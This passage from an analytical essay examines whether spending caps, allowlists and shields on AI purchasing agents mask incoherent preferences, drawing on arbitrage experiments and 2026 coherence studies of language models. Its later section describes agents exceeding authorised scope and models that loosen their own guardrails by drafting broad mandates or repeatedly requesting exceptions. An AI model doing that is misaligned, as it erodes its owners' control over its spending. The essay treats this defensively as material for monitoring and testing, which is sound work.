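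Pranger and Könighofer also warn that replacing an agent's actions after it has chosen them may bias what it learns. Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that the effect depends on the learning method, because some methods take account of such changes and others ignore them. So knowing that a developer trained a purchasing model with a spending cap in place is not enough to predict how the cap affected the model.

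A developer can avoid this problem by adding the guardrail after training. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield for policies that are already trained. The shield treats the policy as a black box, using its outputs without needing access to how it produces them. Users can change the rules while the system is running, and the software recomputes the shield without retraining the policy. Operators of an AI agent have the least reason to change the model under this arrangement, because they can add a rule for each new problem.

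Unlike a permit-or-block rule, their shield can also require that something good eventually happens, such as a robot visiting its charging station. The policy assigns a probability to each action, and the shield raises the probability of actions that lead towards the station. A setting controls how strongly it does this, so the robot can put its work first when the battery is full and go straight to the charger when it is low.

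Anand and colleagues prove that the setting can bring the shielded robot's expected reward as close as desired to what it would earn without a shield, provided the robot can always get from any part of the permitted area to any other. A weak setting preserves the reward, but the robot visits the charger less often. In a purchasing agent, a similar guardrail might prompt the model to accept good offers it would otherwise miss. But the shield needs a map of the possible moves, which is much harder to draw for an open market than for a factory floor.

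### When people lose money to arbitrage

Economists have used preference reversals to test a version of coherence pressure on people. In a preference reversal, someone chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet they turned down. For example, a participant might choose a safe bet with a 90% chance of $10 over a long shot with a 20% chance of $50, but price the safe bet at $8 and the long shot at $12.

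An experimenter can use these answers to take the participant's money. The experimenter sells the long shot to the participant for $12, swaps it for the safe bet, which the participant prefers, and then buys the safe bet back for $8. The participant now has no bet and is $4 poorer. The experimenter can repeat this trading, which economists call arbitrage, for as long as the participant gives the same answers.

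Arbitrage reduced preference reversals in the experiments reported in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (Chu and Chu, 1990) and *Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2001). So losses can make people's answers more consistent within an experiment, without the long periods of evolution that Grace mentions. In *The Market*, List and Millimet used data from field experiments with more than 800 people and found that market experience made preferences more consistent. They examined aggregate market outcomes separately, which is sensible given how well markets of random traders performed.

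People in an arbitrage experiment can respond to the pressure unusually easily, because the person who loses also gives the next answer, and changing an answer takes almost no effort. The participant in the example could lower their price for the long shot from $12 to $7, or start choosing the long shot over the safe bet. Either change would remove the reversal. Lowering the price would also fit Grace's guess that reform usually changes a system only a little.

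The participant could also refuse to trade with the experimenter again. Like adding a guardrail to an AI agent, this would stop the losses, but the participant's prices and choices would still conflict. A fall in losses would therefore be weaker evidence of changed preferences than a fall in reversals.

A deployed AI agent is less able to learn from losses because the company that deployed it bears them, the model may not change between trades, and retraining it could cost more than imposing a cap. The experiments apply better to a model still in training, if its reward falls whenever it loses money and the developer hasn't installed a guardrail that stops the losses first. Even then, the training process has to connect the loss with the inconsistency, which a person may be able to do after one explanation.

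The title of *Rationality spillovers* refers to the possibility that consistency learned in a market carries over to choices outside it. To test a capped AI agent for the same effect, researchers could remove the cap, as Könighofer and colleagues removed the shield, and then offer the model cyclic trades in goods it had not encountered in training.

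## What the composite's behaviour reveals about the model's goals

Of the five steps in the coherence argument, a guardrail most weakens the assumption that the model is the part that changes, because the owner can change a rule instead. The guardrail also reduces the losses that were supposed to prompt a change, although the model without the guardrail will still accept losing offers. An agent that has stopped losing money may therefore run on a model that ranks its options consistently, or on one that would trade in circles if someone removed the rule.

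### Different models, same trades

Suppose the trading agent's allowlist leaves out C, so the agent only ever holds A or B. Compare a model with the usual cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) with a model that ranks A first, B second and C third. Only four offers are possible:

| Agent holds | Seller offers | Cyclic model | Model that ranks A, B, C | Result under the allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
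| A | B | Refuses | Refuses | Keeps A |
| A | C | Asks to swap | Refuses | Keeps A |
| B | A | Asks to swap | Asks to swap | Gets A |
| B | C | Refuses | Refuses | Keeps B |

The result is the same for both models in every row. Someone who sees only the executed trades sees an agent that swaps B for A and otherwise keeps what it has.

A model that ranks the goods A, C, B would leave the same record, and so would one that ranks them C, A, B. The trades show only that the model prefers A to B. Its two preferences involving C could each go either way, so four patterns fit the record. With ten goods and an allowlist that permits four, executed trades can reveal at most 6 of the 45 pairwise preferences, and the other 39 could form about 550 billion patterns.

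A log of the model's proposals is more informative. The cyclic model proposes swapping A for C, which the model that ranks A first never does. A model that ranked C first would also propose that swap, but unlike the cyclic model, it would propose swapping B for C too. So a log that includes both the offers the model refused and the proposals the guardrail blocked is enough to identify the cycle. The log under the $20 cap was not enough because the agent never held B.

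The owner can also add C to the allowlist and watch what the model does. If the seller offers the usual $20 swaps, the cyclic model pays $60 each time it goes around the cycle, while the model that ranks A first keeps A and pays nothing.

Proposal logs also have weaknesses. If the guardrail hides C before the model chooses, there is no request to record. A model that has read the allowlist may stop asking for C even though it would still take it. Training can also make the log overstate what the model would do. A model trained behind a shield may propose actions indiscriminately because it was never penalised for blocked proposals. A request that is certain to fail has no consequences, so it may reveal little about whether the model would take the action if allowed.

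An owner could get better evidence by permitting C on a few randomly chosen days, under a low daily cap. The model's requests would then sometimes have consequences, and the test would cost at most the cap on each of those days. Running the bare model against simulated sellers would cost even less, but the model might behave differently if it detected the test.

### What counts as the same good

Even a full record of an unguarded model's trades leaves some room for interpretation. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, a penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a penny to swap the carrot for an apple. These trades look like a cycle, but they are consistent with maximising expected utility if the agent values a banana more than an apple at the first trade, a carrot more than a banana at the second, and an apple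 more than a carrot at the third. An agent whose values depend on the time in this way has made no mistake.

Bales concludes that any behaviour fits some utility function. So if we know only that an advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility, we cannot predict anything about what it will do. We also need some idea of which utility functions it might have.

Redescribing the goods changes what we would predict about the model, though it doesn't recover the owner's money, as the $50 limit showed. A model whose values depend on the time might stop after one circuit, while a model with cyclic preferences would continue. A tester can distinguish them by making the same offers at different times and in different orders.

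Bales suggests two ways to narrow down the utility functions that future systems might have. We could assume that successful systems tend to have fairly simple ones, or we could study current systems, assuming that later systems will descend from them.

### Language models without a guardrail

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve language models for cycles in their choices between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the returns vary. A menu might offer a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10%, or a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

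Every model favoured a portfolio that had both a higher return and a lower risk than the alternative. The models' choices rarely formed cycles. On a scale where 1 means no cycles, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857 and the other eleven models scored between 0.957 and 1. All twelve were averse to risk, but to different degrees, so a customer's portfolio could depend on which company's model chose it.

The same models also responded to things that should make no difference. Given two identical portfolios, most chose almost entirely by position on the menu. Nine of the twelve scored below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means treating the two alike. Adding a third portfolio worse than both of the others also changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two. Gemma 4 was the most sensitive, with an average score of 0.122. For a single choice, that score would mean the third option had changed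 the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15.

Buchanan and Foster showed each menu in both orders and removed the effect of position before looking for cycles. A deployed agent may see a menu only once, in an order the seller has chosen. If the model finds two goods almost equally attractive, a seller might be able to sell it the first good listed, then reverse the order and sell it the other, charging a small fee each time. An allowlist that permitted both goods would not stop this, though a cap would limit the cost.

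The experiment covered one kind of choice, and because it banned reasoning, it is a poor guide to agents that reason before they buy. It is still useful evidence that a model can rank options sensibly but be easily influenced when the options are close.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, looked for inconsistent probabilities instead. They gave 15 models a stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall within a certain range. Four basic ranges were combined to make 14 questions. The models answered each question in a separate session, for 100 combinations of stock and date. Andrews and Sarkar then treated the answers as betting prices and calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee.

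In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 for one range, 0.3833 for the range next to it, and 0.8167 for the two combined, although the parts add up to only 0.7833. If each ticket paid $1, a bettor could buy a ticket on each part, sell a ticket on the combined range, and keep 3.34 cents whatever happened. The total stake on the three tickets is $3, so the guaranteed profit is about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

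On average, a bettor staking $100 could have guaranteed a profit of 21 cents against the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and $19.94 against the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91), although accuracy varied much less than coherence.

Andrews and Sarkar studied how the wording of a request affects GPT-OSS-120B's coherence. Most of the irrelevant notes they added made its forecasts less coherent, including remarks that the person had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. The worst notes raised the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Random variation explains little of the incoherence, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs.

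Asking all 14 questions in one request removed nearly all of the incoherence. An operator could make that change in the software around the model. Like an instruction in the prompt, it isn't a guardrail, but it can reduce losses without changing the model.

The study measured these models' stated probabilities in a single field, and nobody bet against them. Andrews and Sarkar tested the different wordings on only one model. A model could also give coherent probabilities and still have cyclic preferences, so a good score here would not show that the trading agent's preferences are free of cycles.

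### Whether coherence rises with capability

If models become more coherent as they become more capable, guardrails may only be hiding incoherence that is disappearing anyway. The evidence from 2026 on whether this happens is mixed, partly because researchers measure different things.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, asked 20 models which of two questions they would rather answer, then made each model answer the one it chose. This makes the choices better evidence than survey answers or requests that a guardrail is sure to block. Across 900 pairs of questions, more capable models had fewer cycles in their choices, with a correlation of −0.67.

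Some of this trend may come from weaker models that choose by position. Without the six models with the strongest position bias, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. In a second experiment, where the models chose between pieces of professional work, a similar exclusion left no clear trend. Wang and colleagues reply that a cycle is incoherent whether it comes from position bias or from conflicting values. That is right as far as losses are concerned, since a seller could exploit either kind of cycle.

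Models also showed preferences that developers probably didn't intend. When a task was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, models chose the shorter version more often than they did for creative tasks of similar length. More capable models showed this tendency more strongly. An owner who gives an agent one task at a time would never see it, because the agent has no choice to make. Greater consistency wouldn't necessarily bring a model's goals closer to its owner's.

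Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a more demanding test and found that more capable models did not reliably do better. They wrote 100 "ladders", each describing an outcome in seven versions from worst to best. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should also prefer a better version of that outcome to the same alternative. They compared every version with 30 other statements and counted how often a model's choices were consistent with the full order of the ladder.

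The average across 16 model configurations was 59.5%, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, managed 80.1%. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model did better than the largest:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size in this family, but not everywhere. GLM-4.5 fell from 79.5% to 70.7% when it reasoned.

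A model can fail this test because of a single small dip among seven versions, so a low score doesn't mean that its choices are chaotic. The models nearly always picked the better version when they compared two steps of the same ladder directly. Some failures might also reflect incomplete preferences, where a small improvement doesn't settle the choice. Ajayi and colleagues point out that the models chose decisively instead of wavering. But they ran the models at a setting that removes most of the randomness, so a trivial cue could have decided every repetition the same way.

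In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out indifference and ambiguous wording by writing 175 short, clear questions, most of them about serious matters or with an obviously desirable answer. They sampled 20 answers to each question, and a second AI model grouped the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. Chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Graham and colleagues designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions, so they don't claim that these models are coherent in general.

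Models with narrow additional training did much worse. One of them, trained to write insecure computer code, gave five incompatible descriptions of itself. This suggests that if an operator retrains a model on a narrow set of trades instead of restricting it, the training might remove a cycle but create contradictions elsewhere. Graham and colleagues did restore consistency in some models by mixing ordinary material into the training data, though only in a few trials. Training can also make precise changes. Buchanan and Foster trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to adopt a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices closely matched the target.

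*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's error-incoherence as the random share of its total error. Error is systematic when the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and random when its wrong answer changes each time. Error-incoherence can rise even when the model improves overall. If total error falls from 40 to 10 and the random part falls from 10 to 5, error-incoherence rises from 25% to 50%.

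In Hägele and colleagues' tests of scientific questions, programming and safety, models' errors were more random the longer the models reasoned or acted. The effect of model size varied. In one family of models, larger versions' errors were less random on easy questions and, less clearly, more random on the hardest. Graham and colleagues dispute the measure of randomness, and report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend in the same data.

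None of this contradicts the finding that cycles become rarer. A model could rank suppliers consistently and still make random mistakes in a long negotiation. More capable models seem to be more consistent in simple choices between two things. The evidence is weaker for consistency across many related choices or over a long task, which the forecast of stable goals requires.

### What a guarded model may become

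There is reason to think guarded models can stay incoherent for a long time. Bales questions the assumption that heavy investment in making AI capable will make it impossible to exploit, though he doesn't discuss guardrails. He gives the example of company boards that decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board's preferences form a cycle even though each member's preferences can be consistent. Companies face fierce competition and still use majority voting, presumably because the cycles do them little harm or the benefits of voting outweigh the harm.

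Bales adds that an exploiter would have to know the AI's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to trade. Someone who met all three conditions might find it easier to lie to the AI, which would also work on a consistent agent. Making preferences consistent also takes effort that could go elsewhere, such as into understanding financial markets better.

Removing a cycle from its preferences may even make things worse from an AI's own point of view. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it designs a successor that consistently ranks A above C. The successor will give up resources to swap C for A, but the first AI prefers C. An AI that can redesign itself therefore won't necessarily remove its own cycles.

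Bales defends only the weaker claim that advanced AI will face some pressure to behave more like an expected-utility maximiser, especially in situations that are common or where exploitation is a serious risk. A good spending rule reduces the risk of exploitation.

The most serious objection is that exploitation isn't the only source of pressure towards consistency. Developers want agents that can work on long tasks. An agent planning a conference can't finish if it books one city on Monday and another on Tuesday, even if nobody is trying to take its money. Training that rewards finished work would penalise this kind of inconsistency, and a cap on payments would not prevent that penalty.

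Developers are also training models directly for consistency. According to *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), this includes training them to behave the same way when two prompts differ only in an irrelevant cue. If this works, it could reduce the effect of irrelevant remarks, such as those about coffee and phone batteries. But the same paper acknowledges that models do not yet keep a stable persona through long sessions, and the errors that Hägele and colleagues measured became more random as tasks grew longer. Those results describe models that had already finished training, so more training on long tasks might still work, but developers can't assume it will.

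Training on long tasks might also produce only the consistency the tasks require. An agent could learn to stick to one city for a conference and still trade A for B, B for C and C for A, if nothing in its training depended on those trades.

For limiting a company's losses, little of this matters, because the composite is what spends the money. A rule that limits stakes to $100 holds the guaranteed loss to $19.94 even with forecasts as incoherent as Mistral Small's were on average. The rules may also be a few lines of readable code, whereas Andrews and Sarkar needed 365,100 queries to study one kind of forecast in 15 models. The rules are worth studying carefully, including how they combine and which losses they leave out.

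But this view can't replace tests of the model if the company plans to raise the cap or use the model elsewhere. Confidence in the composite also depends on the guardrail staying the same.

### Guardrails that respond to the model

In 2026, AI developers reported agents acting outside the scope they had authorised. An agent's behaviour can also loosen a guardrail without breaching it. Suppose an owner starts with a $100 monthly cap and raises it by $20 after every month in which the agent reaches it, reasonably assuming that a busy agent needs more money. The cyclic agent's proposals reach the cap every month, so the cap keeps rising even though the model never tries to raise it. By the twelfth month the cap is $320, and the agent has lost $2,520 in the year, compared with $1,200 under a fixed cap.

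The model can also influence its guardrail more directly. In AP2, the shopping agent drafts the mandate that will later restrict it, and a user in a hurry might approve a permissive one. An approver may also come to rely on the explanations the model attaches to its requests.

A model with consistent preferences could be more of a problem here than one with cyclic preferences. If a model steadily prefers a supplier that the rules exclude, it might keep asking for exceptions, or draft mandates broad enough to include the supplier. Each small change to the rules would take it further in the same direction. A model with cyclic preferences has no such direction, at least in the goods it trades. A guardrail may therefore protect better against money pumps than against a stable goal that the owner doesn't share.

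Owners should therefore record the agent's requests to change the rules as well as its requests to spend money. One request for a higher limit is weak evidence of a goal, but a long series of requests that all favour the same supplier would be much better evidence than the purchases the rules allowed.

### Predictions with and without a guardrail

The experiments on language models described above put no spending rule between the model and its choices, so they can't show what a guardrail does to coherence over time. But the rival views predict different results in tests that researchers could run:

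| Test, with the guardrail off | If guardrails relieve the pressure on models | If training makes models coherent anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Offer the model cyclic trades in goods its rules used to permit, and in goods they used to block | More cycles among the blocked goods | Equally few cycles in both |
| Compare two copies of a model, one trained with a rule that stops losses and one without | The copy trained with the rule loses more | Both lose about the same |
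| Test successive generations of models that have always worked under strict rules | Cycles persist | Cycles become rarer |

Comparing two copies would most resemble the snake experiment, where training behind a strict shield led to fewer wins once the shield was off. An intermediate result is quite possible, since general training might remove the obvious cycles but leave those that appear only among unfamiliar goods or after many steps.

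Researchers could test whether the rules matter more than the model by copying Gode and Sunder's method with the guardrail in place. They would run several models under the same rule, then one model under several rules, and see which change affected the losses more. The choice of model should matter little under a tight cap but a great deal with no rule.

Records from ordinary business would be harder to interpret. They will probably show that agents operating without strict limits are more coherent than guarded ones. Losses might explain this, because owners retrained or replaced the models that lost money. But owners are also more likely to lift the limits on models that have already proved reliable, which would produce the same pattern even if losses had no effect. Researchers would have to assign the limits at random to separate the two explanations.
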